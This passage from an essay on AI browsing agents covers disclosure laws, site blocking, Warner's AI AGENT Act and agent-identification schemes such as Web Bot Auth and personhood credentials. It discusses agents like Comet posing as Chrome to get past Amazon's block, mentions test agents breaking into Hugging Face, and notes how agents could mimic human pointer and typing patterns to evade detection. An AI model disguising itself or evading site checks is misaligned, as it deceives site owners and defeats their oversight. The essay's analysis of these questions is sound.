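Even for human agents, the doctrine is weak evidence of what honesty requires. Dempster examines four theories that try to justify it and rejects them all. He thinks it began as a custom among merchants and that lawyers should admit it is an anomaly. He quotes Lord Sumption, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, who wrote that the rule survives "on account of its antiquity rather than its coherence". Merchants evidently found it convenient to tolerate silence about who was buying, but that doesn't oblige website owners to tolerate silence about automation.

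### Why browsers borrow each other's names

People who defend disguised agents can point to a much closer precedent on the web. Browsers have sent misleading names since the 1990s. Netscape's browser, known inside the company as Mozilla, could display pages divided into frames, and many sites sent those pages only to browsers whose user-agent string contained "Mozilla". Microsoft's Internet Explorer could soon display frames too, so Microsoft put "Mozilla" in its string to get the same pages.

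Later browser makers did the same. The developers of Konqueror, a Linux browser, described its engine as "like Gecko", referring to the engine in Mozilla's browsers. Apple built Safari on Konqueror's engine and kept the phrase, and Google copied much of Safari's user-agent string when it built Chrome. On Educated Guesswork, Rescorla calls the resulting string an archaeological record of the history of browsers. Many sites search the string for a familiar word, so a new browser that gives only its own name may receive a broken page.

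Mozilla's documentation warns developers not to change a site's behaviour according to the user-agent string, because this often causes bugs, but sites do it anyway. Rescorla notes that Brave often sends Chrome's string, as Vivaldi does. Both browsers use the same underlying code as Chrome, so a site that treats them differently from Chrome has usually made a mistake, though some may do it on purpose.

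The current technical standard for web requests, published in 2022, discourages programs from using another program's name. But under the same standard, when a program does this, sites can assume the user wants the page made for that other browser. Engineers therefore share an understanding of what the false name means, much as in the settings where Shiffrin thinks nobody should take a statement at face value. When Comet identifies itself as Chrome, it correctly indicates to a site which kind of page it can display, because both browsers run on the same underlying code.

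A provider that leaves out its agent's name to avoid broken pages is following an old custom, but that custom doesn't excuse hiding the agent to get past a block. A browser can request the pages meant for Chrome and still identify itself. Microsoft Edge does this by sending Chrome's string with its own abbreviation added at the end. Comet could have done the same when Amazon asked it to identify its agent.

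Rescorla would answer that an added name lets sites discriminate against the software that carries it, which is why browsers began copying each other. He also extends his comparison with ad blockers to lawsuits, arguing that on Amazon's reasoning, a site that banned ad blockers could sue a browser maker for failing to announce a built-in one. This is a serious objection to legal liability, particularly for the maker of software that a user chose. It is a weaker defence of answering a direct question falsely, because a browser maker can defend users' choices without telling the site anything untrue.

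### Whether Ana must explain her tools

People don't normally tell the businesses they deal with what tools they use. Ana doesn't have to tell the restaurant that her browser filled in her address or that a translation program helped her read the menu.

The case for staying silent is strongest when disclosing the agent would reveal something private. If blind people relied on agents much more than others did, an agent that declared itself would give every site a hint about its user's health. In Hirsch's case, silence protected the Crosses from sellers who might have refused them because of their race. Someone with good reason to expect discrimination has a much stronger claim to keep quiet than someone who only wants to avoid a delay.

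A general duty to disclose would also need a boundary between automation and ordinary help. A browser shouldn't have to disclose that it filled in Ana's telephone number. An agent probably should have to disclose its role if it chooses the restaurant, picks the time and confirms the booking while she is in a meeting. The answer is less clear if the agent fills in the whole form but waits for Ana to read it and press the last button. A site could ask a more precise question, such as whether a person has reviewed the booking.

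In Scanlon's example of a duty to volunteer information, you find in conversation that you know something that would save a person great trouble in her life's main project, and it would be wrong to keep it from her out of mere indifference. An agent can disclose automation in a line of text with almost no effort, so indifference would be a poor excuse for its provider too. But the information may hardly matter to a restaurant with empty tables, and Ana may have a real reason to stay silent if disclosure would get her agent blocked.

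Ana's agent may therefore usually stay silent on a page whose owner gives no sign of caring about automation. Once the owner has asked, whether through a checkbox, a posted rule or a direct request to the provider, staying silent to get past her objection becomes hard to distinguish from using a disguise. The agent can decline to answer and leave, or call Ana. Making a false statement needs a much better excuse, like that of the blind woman who can't get her prescription any other way.

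### What bot-disclosure laws cover

Laws about bots that hide what they are mostly concern bots that talk to people. California's law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate or interact online with "another person" in the state while intending to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the bot's user also means to deceive the other person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

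This law defines "person" to include companies, so Amazon or a restaurant business could count as the one a bot misled. The requirement about content is a bigger obstacle. Ana's agent asks for a table for four on Friday, which is what she wants. Even if the agent ticks "I am human", the restaurant's owner would have to show that the tick was meant to deceive her about the content of the booking. The law also defines a bot as an automated account where none, or almost none, of the actions are the result of a person, which may not describe an account that Ana mostly uses herself.

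Article 50 of the EU's AI Act protects a narrower group. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with "natural persons" (human beings) so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The rule doesn't cover an agent filling in a booking form that only software reads, even if a human owner later looks at the reservations.

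So the same errand can fall under different rules depending on how the agent carries it out. If Ana's agent phones a waiter at a restaurant in Paris, its provider must make sure the waiter learns that the caller is an AI. If the agent books the same table through the restaurant's website, Article 50 doesn't require it to tell anyone. If the website opens a chat with the waiter halfway through the booking, the requirement applies from then on.

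## May a site refuse an agent that has identified itself?

A site may turn an agent away because it identified itself. Suppose Ana sends her agent on errands to ten sites, and four of them block any agent that identifies itself. Her agent finishes six errands and leaves her the other four. Her neighbour's agent poses as Chrome and finishes nine. After a month of this, Ana may well switch to her neighbour's provider. If sites block every agent that identifies itself, users of honest agents lose the service, and providers that hide their agents gain customers.

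Perplexity faced this choice when Amazon asked it to identify Comet, and OpenAI faces it each time its cloud browser signs a request.

Site owners can also lose by blocking honest agents, because they may end up with just as many agents, most of them disguised, and no identified provider to complain to. But an owner who admits honest agents deals alone with any problems they cause, while sharing the benefit of more honest traffic with every other site. Owners therefore have as little reason to go first as providers do.

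### Does an unfair block excuse a disguise?

A restaurant owner who refuses Ana's agent without a good reason treats Ana unfairly. That doesn't justify the agent posing as a person, because its provider would again be deciding whether a block was unfair, and would profit each time it decided so. Ana also has honest options, such as booking the table herself, eating somewhere else, or telling the owner why the restaurant lost a customer.

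The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described civil disobedience as breaking a law openly to persuade the majority to change it. He called breaking a law in secret "conscientious evasion", and gave the example of people who defied a fugitive slave law. An agent that poses as Chrome to buy detergent also acts in secret, but with far less at stake. A provider that wanted to protest openly could have its agents identify themselves and accept being blocked, then publish a list of the sites that refused them.

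Ana could also complain to the FTC. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the agency could treat some blocking as an unfair practice. It would have to show that the block caused consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed it. The agency would struggle to show the second point if Ana could have done the errand by hand in five minutes.

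A rival shop may let Ana's agent in. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has launched a feature that lets agents find products and check out securely, according to Wu. Switching shops is a good remedy when Ana wants detergent, which many shops sell, but it won't help if only one site sells the ticket she wants.

Disguising an agent is most excusable when the errand is important, the site's owner has no good reason to refuse, and the user has no other way in. The blind woman who can't renew her prescription meets all three conditions. But even her case excuses a disguise only for that one errand, and doesn't justify a provider disguising all its agents all the time.

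### Three tests for a restriction

To separate fair blocks from unfair ones, Pattison and colleagues propose a principle of proportional restriction, under which a site may restrict agents only in proportion to concrete risks. They borrow three tests that courts use to review laws limiting people's rights:

1. The restriction is connected to its aim, so it really does help to achieve what the owner says it is for.
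2. It is necessary, because no gentler measure would achieve the same aim.
3. It is not excessive, meaning that its costs don't outweigh its benefits.

A risk is concrete if there is evidence about that class of agent, such as past incidents, audits or safety tests. Speculation about what an agent might do doesn't count.

Pattison and colleagues' good reasons for blocking include server load, fraud, safety and other people's privacy. A site may also stop an agent from doing something that would be illegal if its principal did it, such as insider trading, but it should target that conduct and not agents in general. An online pharmacy could therefore stop agents from buying controlled drugs, but that wouldn't justify stopping Ana's agent from buying toothpaste. The bad reasons include locking in customers' data and protecting the site's competitive position. Pattison and colleagues also warn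 against site owners who cite security when they want to favour their own agent.

The three tests don't determine which aims are legitimate. A ban on rival agents may be a very effective, even necessary, way to protect a monopoly, so whether a refusal is justified depends largely on the lists of good and bad reasons.

The principle is also demanding for a small business. Pattison and colleagues justify it by saying that a private actor with power over other people's lawful conduct should use that power sparingly. Amazon has such power over many shoppers and sellers, but a twelve-table restaurant has very little, since Ana can eat elsewhere. It seems excessive to make the owner gather evidence and compare alternatives before she decides how to take bookings.

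### A ticket queue, a support forum and a shop

A ticket seller that wants buyers to compete at human speed can easily show that banning agents serves that aim. Showing that the ban is necessary is harder, because the seller could hold a lottery instead. The seller could answer that a lottery needs stricter identity checks, which would burden every fan. If so, a ban during the first hour of the sale might be the least restrictive measure that works. After the rush, the ban would no longer protect slower buyers.

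In most of the earlier examples, site owners used being human as a proxy for something else they wanted, such as low volume. But in an online forum where people recovering from addiction support each other, members want to talk to people who have been through the same thing, so even a polite, honest agent that posts once a week spoils what they came for. Pattison and colleagues accept that such spaces may keep agents out, though they treat this as an exception that needs concrete justification.

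If the forum bans agents from posting, it still has to decide whether a member may have one read the forum to her. She might need an agent because of poor eyesight, but other members may not want their confessions sent to an AI company's servers. Instead of banning all reading agents, the forum could allow those that run entirely on the member's own device. It could also let a member use AI to help her write, provided she reads and approves every message.

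The third case is a shop that blocks agents because they ignore its sponsored products. The block is connected to the aim of protecting advertising income, since people who shop by hand see the adverts. But it is probably unnecessary, because the shop could instead charge agents a fee or raise the commission it takes from sellers. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that the aim is legitimate. A shop has a weaker case here than a publisher of free articles, because it still earns money when the agent buys something. Its case is weaker still if it lets its own agent ignore the adverts.

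### The owner's right to refuse

Many site owners would reject the tests outright. They own and pay for the servers, so they decide what to offer on them. A restaurant owner can take bookings only by telephone or close on Mondays without showing that a milder measure would fail. On this view, an agent's provider has to persuade the site owner to let it in, and the owner doesn't have to justify refusing. Some platforms are strict with users too. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban anyone who experimented with automated access of the kind OpenClaw offers.

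American competition law mostly supports site owners. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), a law firm that bought its telephone service from one of Verizon's rivals accused Verizon of giving rivals poor access to its network. A 1996 telecommunications law required Verizon to share the network, but the firm argued that Verizon had also violated the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. The Supreme Court disagreed, citing the general rule that a company has "no duty to aid competitors". It reasoned that forced sharing could discourage companies from building networks and that judges were poorly suited to setting the terms.

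The rule has exceptions. In Aspen Skiing (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. An agent's provider could point out that its customers also pay Amazon full price. But the ski company had cooperated with its rival for years, whereas Amazon objected to Perplexity's shopping agents early on. In Trinko, the Court placed Aspen Skiing at or near the outer limit of liability.

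Pattison and colleagues see more hope in cases about redesigned products. C. R. Bard, a medical company, lost an antitrust case over changing its biopsy gun so that it no longer accepted other companies' needles. Pattison and colleagues argue that a site that redesigns its pages only to shut out other companies' agents could fail even the test most favourable to platforms, which is whether the change made economic sense apart from excluding rivals. Amazon could answer that a block that keeps shoppers looking at sponsored products makes economic sense even if Amazon has no agent of its own.

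Pattison and colleagues concede that Trinko is a serious obstacle, and mostly want legislators to change the law. They answer the argument from ownership by repeating the comparison with ad blockers and by pointing out that platforms claim to be neutral when someone tries to hold them responsible for what users do, so it is awkward for them to dictate how those users may visit. The point about neutrality works well against a large marketplace but is weak against a restaurant, which never claimed to be neutral.

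### Amazon's own shopping agent

Amazon also uses an agent, the "Buy for Me" feature that Wu mentions, to complete purchases on other retailers' sites for its customers.

Amazon's objection to Comet may be consistent with running "Buy for Me", though it looks hypocritical. Amazon complained that Perplexity disguised Comet and kept coming back after Amazon had said no. If "Buy for Me" identifies itself and stays away from any retailer that objects, Amazon is following the same rule it wants Perplexity to follow.

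Even a consistent rule can favour the larger company. A small retailer that refuses Amazon's agent loses access to many shoppers, while Amazon loses very few by refusing a small company's agent. If each site may refuse any agent, more shops will probably admit Amazon's agent than a start-up's, even if the start-up's is better. Ana would then have a reason to choose Amazon's agent unrelated to how well it serves her.

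This is the best competition argument for limiting the right to refuse, and it applies mainly to platforms large enough to steer customers toward their own agents. It gives Ana no claim against a restaurant that refuses all agents, including Amazon's.

### People whom the human check shuts out

For Ana, a blocked agent usually means a few minutes of typing. It is much worse for someone who can't use the page without help. Since 2005, a note from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's technical standards, has documented how CAPTCHAs exclude disabled people. The note is called *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*. A blind person can't see a picture puzzle, and a screen reader can't describe the pictures without giving away the answer. Many sites offer a sound version, but deaf people can't use it and people who hear well often find it difficult. Someone who is both deaf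 and blind may be unable to use either version. Puzzles can also defeat people with dyslexia or other learning disabilities.

Under W3C's accessibility guidelines, a site may use a CAPTCHA if it also offers a version that relies on a different sense. Since 2023, the guidelines have also included a rule that people shouldn't have to solve a puzzle or remember a password to log in, unless the site offers another method or lets a tool, such as a password manager, help them. The basic version of this rule allows tests that ask people to recognise objects, so a site can follow it and keep a picture-grid CAPTCHA.

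Checks without puzzles remove much of this burden, but they rely on how a visitor behaves. Someone who moves through a page with a keyboard or a switch may be classed as unusual by software designed around mouse use.

An AI agent could help many of these people with both the human check and badly designed pages that a screen reader can't make sense of. If a site blocks the agent, they may be unable to pass the check or use the pages. Under Pattison and colleagues' third test, this is a serious harm to weigh against whatever the block achieves.

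The site could admit agents only for disabled users, but it would then have to ask people to prove a disability before they could buy a train ticket. Admitting everyone's agents would avoid that. The site could also make the page itself accessible or offer the same service by phone. Disability law in the United States and the European Union already requires many businesses to make their services accessible, but usually leaves them some choice about how. So a disabled person has a strong claim to some form of access that works for her, and a claim to use her agent when the site offers nothing else.

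### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill in the U.S. Senate would take away much of the largest sites' freedom to refuse agents that identify themselves. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, and the official record lists no cosponsors (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers retail, social media, personal finance, communications and AI products and services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. A large enough chatbot service might therefore have to admit its competitors' agents. Ana's restaurant is too small to be covered, so it could still refuse any agent.

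A covered platform would have to let its users appoint agents to shop, post and manage their accounts "on the same terms as a user". It would also have to provide an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and give competitors' agents access equivalent to its own agent's. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

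The platform could refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered with the FTC, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also set security and privacy standards. If it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

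Agents and their providers would have duties too. Each provider would have to register with a federal agency before its agents used the interface, and the FTC or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC would write rules so that platforms could verify that a request came on a user's behalf. An agent would have to keep records of what it did, follow its user's directions and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. It couldn't use the user's data for advertising or other secondary commercial purposes, even if the user had accepted terms allowing it. Someone who ran an agent only for herself would also count as a provider, so Ana might have to register before using an agent on her own laptop.

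Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the same main duties in the introduced bill. It notes that the bill sends agents through a separate "door" and doesn't address agents that visit as the user by controlling the user's browser. An agent using the separate door would have no reason to tick "I am human", because the platform would have built that door for software. But if a provider preferred to use the browser, the bill might not resolve a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity.

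### Criticism of the bill

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that anyone can yet check what the draft would require. She points out that current systems don't produce a reliable account of why an agent acted as it did. When several agents work together, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. An agent also has to guess at much of what its user wants, so if it picks an expensive dishwasher, an honest mistake may be hard to tell from a choice that benefits its provider.

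Goodman also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to run the register. In Trump v. Slaughter (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. The register would determine which agents can enter the largest sites, so an administration could use it to help or punish an AI company. Goodman adds that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta under its Digital Markets Act.

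Her doubts about auditing aren't necessarily a reason to reject the bill. She notes that lawmakers can speed up a technology's development by requiring it, and that releasing a draft first was a tacit admission that the tools weren't ready. Waiting is less likely to resolve her concern about the FTC.

The bill also leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. The draft would only have federal agencies form a working group to propose ways to keep agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes from harming businesses and the government. The firm also asks how far forced access would give attackers more ways into a platform. That question became more pressing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers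 share AI models. Warner cited the attack when he introduced the bill.

The draft handles the shop that protects its advertising better than it handles the other two cases. It contains no exception for spaces meant only for people, so a large social network might have trouble keeping agents out of its support groups. A ticket seller with enough customers would have a similar problem, because the draft ties usage limits to the cost, complexity and risk for the platform, and a fast agent that buys one ticket at full price costs the seller almost nothing. The draft doesn't mention the other buyers, who lose out when the agent gets ahead of them.

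Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Warner would have to introduce it again.

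## How can an agent show that it acts for a real person?

Warner's bill would leave the FTC to decide how a platform verifies that a request comes on a user's behalf. Engineers have built or proposed several ways to do parts of this. They are easier to compare with a list of what a site may want to know about a visitor:

1. The visitor is automated.
2. A particular company or person operates it.
3. A real person authorized it to do this task.
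4. That person isn't sending a thousand others.

Few sites need all four facts. Ana's restaurant could probably manage with the second and a phone number. A ticket seller would care most about the fourth, because Ben can truthfully say that he authorized each of his thousand agents.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, the draft standard that OpenAI's cloud browser uses, proves the second fact. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. If Ana's agent runs on its provider's computers and asks for the restaurant's booking page, the process goes like this:

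1. The provider creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't produce one.
2. The provider publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own domain.
3. The agent's software signs the request. The signature covers the restaurant's domain name, the time of signing and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours later. The request also tells the restaurant where to find the directory.
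4. The restaurant's server, or a company that handles traffic for it, gets the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
5. The restaurant decides whether to admit the agent, limit it, show it a CAPTCHA or block it.

Because the signature covers the domain name, a dishonest site that receives it can't use it to pose as Ana's agent at the restaurant. Someone who copied the request could still send it to the restaurant again. Meunier and Major therefore recommend adding a random value that the agent uses only once, so the restaurant's site can reject a repeated request.

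The check can also fail for other reasons, such as the provider's directory being offline, that leave the site unable to tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major would have the site treat such a request as unverified, neither trusted nor malicious.

A signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. It is also more precise than a network address, since many agents run on computers their providers rent from cloud companies. An agent that sends Chrome's name so that pages display properly can still identify its operator in the signature.

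### Why the signature doesn't identify Ana

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working group on the standard. Its charter, in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers AI agents that act for users but excludes authenticating the users themselves, defining a vocabulary for the purposes of bots, and scoring bots' reputations.

Meunier and Major go further and forbid operators to tie a signing key to a specific human. They say a key should represent a company, a role or a piece of software. If Ana had her own key, every site she sent an agent to could recognise her, and the sites could combine their records about her.

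Their draft allows several parties to sign the same request. In their example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by someone else. The agent signs the request, and the browser then signs it again, covering the agent's signature as well. The site can then tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice authorized the agent.

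A valid signature shows the site that it is dealing with an operator of automated clients, which comes close to proving the first fact. But Xu and Li point out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent's identity, so the signature doesn't show that an AI model is doing the work. The site can infer very little from a missing signature, because signing is voluntary.

### Who signs requests in late 2026

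The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025. The group was supposed to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and a guide to good practice in August, but its page lists no documents for either milestone. An IETF (2026) agenda shows that Meunier and Major's draft was scheduled for discussion on 22 July, still as their own draft rather than the group's. The draft's intended status is "informational", whereas the charter commits the group to a standards-track specification. The draft expires on 28 December 2026 unless they replace it.

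Companies haven't waited for the standard. In April 2026, Cloudflare listed OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS and itself among the companies that sign requests from their platforms. Several of them sign only part of their traffic:

- AWS offers signing in AgentCore Browser, a service on which developers run their own agents. AWS's *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* describes the feature as a preview, and it is off unless the developer turns it on.
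- Google signs some requests from some of its agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, it advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and user-agent strings for now.
- Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its assistant, around 12 October, about three weeks after Amazon blocked it. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Meta made no announcement and that few requests carried a signature by the end of the month. The finding comes from DataDome, a company that sells bot detection.

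AWS names Cloudflare, HUMAN Security, Akamai and DataDome as companies that can check its signatures for websites. A small restaurant that uses one of these services would not have to handle a key itself. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that the company checks the signature on its own network and lets its customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

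So far, a site can use signatures to admit agents it trusts, but it can't safely assume that every unsigned request sent under Meta's or Google's name is fake. With the AWS service, "who operates it" can also have two answers. The signature confirms that a request came from AgentCore, but it doesn't identify the AWS customer that built the agent and chose what it does.

### When thousands of users share one signature

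An agent platform sends requests for many different people, and a signature alone doesn't let a site tell which requests are for which person. In July 2025, at the meeting where engineers discussed setting up the working group, Google's reCAPTCHA team warned in its slides that fighting abuse becomes "much harder" if a site can't make that distinction.

Suppose 10,000 customers of one provider send agents to a forum, and ten of those customers are spammers like Ben. All the requests carry the same valid signature. The forum can block the provider and lose 9,990 honest visitors, or admit it and keep the spam. Limiting the provider's total traffic would slow down all its customers, and Ben's agents might use up most of the allowance before Ana's agent arrives.

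Google's team asked for a way to tell one customer's traffic from another's without learning who the customers are. For example, the provider could give each customer a random code and attach it to all of that customer's requests to the forum. The forum could then block ten codes. If the provider used a different code for Ana at every site, the sites couldn't combine their records of her.

The team also wanted sites to be able to report a particular interaction to the provider as abusive. The provider could then deal with Ben's account directly, and would have reason to, because his behaviour damages its reputation with every site that checks signatures.

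The draft standard allows such codes, because an agent may sign extra information along with its request. But Meunier and Major warn against signing anything that would let others link a user's activity across different settings, so the provider would have to design the codes carefully. The forum would also have to trust the provider to count each person only once, because Ben would get 50 codes if he opened 50 accounts with the provider.

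The problem was still unsolved in November 2026. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide their users from the server, and proposes that companies work together to identify and manage this traffic.

### A token that links Ana to her agent

To verify the third fact, a site needs evidence from Ana as well as from her agent's provider. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to supply it. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that a person can use to let a calendar service read her airline bookings, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the person is.

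Their design uses three tokens, which are signed pieces of data that a site can check:

- The user's ID token contains information about Ana. An identity provider issues it after she logs in, just as it does for ordinary logins today.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent is able to do and where it is known to fail.
- The delegation token authorizes that agent to act for Ana. She signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or a different agent.

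The delegation token can also state what Ana has allowed the agent to do, called its scope, and when that permission expires. She might authorize one booking at the restaurant this Friday for up to four people, with a deposit of at most 40 dollars. The restaurant would check that the three tokens belong together, that Ana hasn't withdrawn her permission, and that the request is within the scope. If the agent asked for a table for twelve, the restaurant could refuse.

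Ana is unlikely to write her instructions in a form that a computer can enforce. South and colleagues propose having a language model turn them into precise rules for her to review. They prefer rules about which accounts, files and services an agent may use, because a conventional program can enforce those. Ordinary language is easier for Ana, but they consider it too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. A fixed rule also limits the damage if someone hijacks the agent, because nothing the agent reads on a web page can raise the 40-dollar limit.

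If the restaurant trusts the identity provider, these tokens cover the first three facts. They also reduce Ana's privacy, because the restaurant learns who she is and the identity provider may be able to see where she goes. South and colleagues suggest digital credentials that reveal only the details a site needs, although these would take more work to deploy.

The fourth fact depends on how carefully the identity provider checks people. South and colleagues would accept an email account as the link to the user. Ben can open as many email accounts as he likes and sign a valid delegation token from each.

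In practice, the restaurant's booking form has nowhere to put a delegation token. South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation acknowledges that agents that click through pages bypass the controls sites build into their interfaces for software. Authenticated delegation therefore suits a large shop that builds a separate interface for agents, as Warner's bill would require, but it helps much less when an agent has to use the page built for people.

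### Proving that there is one person, without a name

South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person. If each person can get only one credential, a site can count people without knowing their names.

In one possible design, Ana shows her passport to an issuer. The issuer checks that she has no credential yet, then signs, without seeing it, a secret number s stored on her phone. When her agent visits a site, her phone computes a code H(s, site), using a function H chosen so that nobody can work out s from the code. The phone also produces a mathematical proof that the code comes from a secret the issuer signed, without revealing which one.

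Ana's code is the same every time she visits the forum, so the forum can count her requests. Her code at the restaurant looks unrelated to her forum code. If Ben sends 500 agents to the forum with his credential, they all show the same code, and the forum can make them share one allowance.

A further change would stop the forum from linking her posts to each other. If the forum allows five posts a day, her phone could compute H(s, forum, date, k), where k is a number from 1 to 5, and prove that k is in that range. Each post would get a different code, but a sixth post would have to reuse one, and the forum would reject that post.

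Sites already use simpler anonymous credentials. Since 2019, Cloudflare has accepted Privacy Pass tokens, which let a visitor prove that it passed an earlier check, such as a CAPTCHA, without letting the site link the visit to any other. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide people's network addresses. But a token from a solved CAPTCHA doesn't show that its holder is a different person from the last holder, because Ben can get more tokens by solving more CAPTCHAs or paying someone to solve them.

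Privacy Pass is also slow to stop abuse. If an issuer gives a visitor 100 tokens and the visitor starts misbehaving after using two, the issuer can't cancel the other 98. Cloudflare is helping to develop replacements, including one that would let a visitor prove a good history with a site without revealing which past visitor it was. Eric Rescorla has brought a related proposal to the IETF's Web Bot Auth group. His draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), is meant to let a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a specific sender, according to its abstract.

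Cloudflare argues that all these designs can be decentralized, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. A one-person credential keeps Ana anonymous and Ben accountable, so somebody has to govern who may issue it. Two issuers that don't compare records could each give Ben a credential. But a single issuer could refuse people who have no passport, which would shut them out of any site that required the credential. Cloudflare also worries that a system for proving one thing about a visitor will make it easy for sites to demand proof of other things, such as owning a recent phone.

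### Lending the credential

Ana gains nothing by lending her credential to many of her own agents. If the forum allows each person five posts a day, her 50 agents still get five posts between them.

Lending it to Ben's agents is a different matter. He could pay 500 people for the use of their credentials and get 2,500 posts a day. A designer has several ways to discourage this, each with a weakness:

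- The phone could store the secret in a chip that won't release it, so that Ana can't simply send Ben a copy. But she could leave her phone connected to his computer and let it answer his requests.
- The site could make the lender bear the consequences. Ana would lose her own allowance while Ben used it, and if the forum blocked her code for spam she couldn't get a new one. This matters little to someone who never visits the forum.
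- The phone could ask for Ana's fingerprint each time. That would make large-scale lending tedious, but it would also interrupt her in the meeting that made her send an agent in the first place.

None of these would stop someone who is willing to sell a credential, but they would raise Ben's costs. At 5 dollars each, 500 credentials would cost him 2,500 dollars, whereas email accounts might cost a few cents apiece. That would make most forum spam unprofitable. It might not deter a ticket broker who can make 100 dollars on each seat, so a ticket seller would still want to check who turns up at the door.

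A one-person credential also doesn't show that Ana approved this particular task. A thief who controlled her phone could produce the same proof. To verify both the third and fourth facts, a site would need a delegation token tied to the credential.

| Method | Automated? | Operator? | Authorized by a real person? | Limited per person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if honest | Easy to fake | No | No |
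| Web Bot Auth | Yes, when signed | Yes, though perhaps only the platform | No | No |
| Delegation tokens | Yes | Yes, if the agent's token names it | Yes, if the site trusts the identity provider | Only if each person gets one identity |
| One-person credential | No | No | Shows a person, but not her consent to the task | Yes, unless people lend it |

### Recognising agents that don't identify themselves

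All of these methods work only if the agent cooperates. To detect agents that don't, a site has to infer automation from how a visitor behaves.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well this works. They built a website that recorded visitors' typing, scrolling, mouse movements and browser details. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Anthropic's browser extension, each completed 1,000 trials divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same three tasks on their own computers.

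The agents were easy to spot. Their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers travelled across the page. Some agents pasted whole answers into a form. Others typed, but with an average gap of less than a hundredth of a second between keys. They scrolled in sudden jumps.

Wang and colleagues trained a program to identify each visitor as a human or one of the seven agents. They report an F1 score of 0.999 when the program used only behaviour and 0.82 when it used only browser details. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program misses visitors of a given type or wrongly assigns others to it.

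The score fell when they tested the program on a task that wasn't in its training data. Behaviour alone gave between 0.63 and 0.80, and behaviour combined with browser details gave between 0.93 and 0.97. The second range is probably a better guide to a real website, which won't look like the researchers' pages. Even that range may be too optimistic, because the program was trained on only these seven agents and the people were all undergraduates.

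Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and tested the seven agents again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and the researchers think Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The other six agents, which disclosed less about themselves, finished their tasks. A site owner using those controls would have blocked an agent for the disclosure she presumably wanted. Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

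These signs of automation may not last. A provider could make its agent move the pointer along a curve and type at human speed.

### Telling agents from simpler programs

Xu and Li, who proposed the reading test for agents, also studied whether a site could recognise an agent without setting a test. They mainly wanted to separate agents from simple scripts, so that a site could admit the agents. Twelve people, several scripts and three kinds of agent shopped for Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive and wireless mice on a test website. Some scripts tried to pass as people or agents.

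The researchers trained four classifiers to sort visits into humans, scripts and agents, using 40 measurements of each visit. They trained them on two of the shopping tasks and tested them on the third, rotating which task was used for testing. Accuracy on the 600 test visits averaged 95.8%. The best classifier made no errors, and the worst misclassified 47 scripts as agents.

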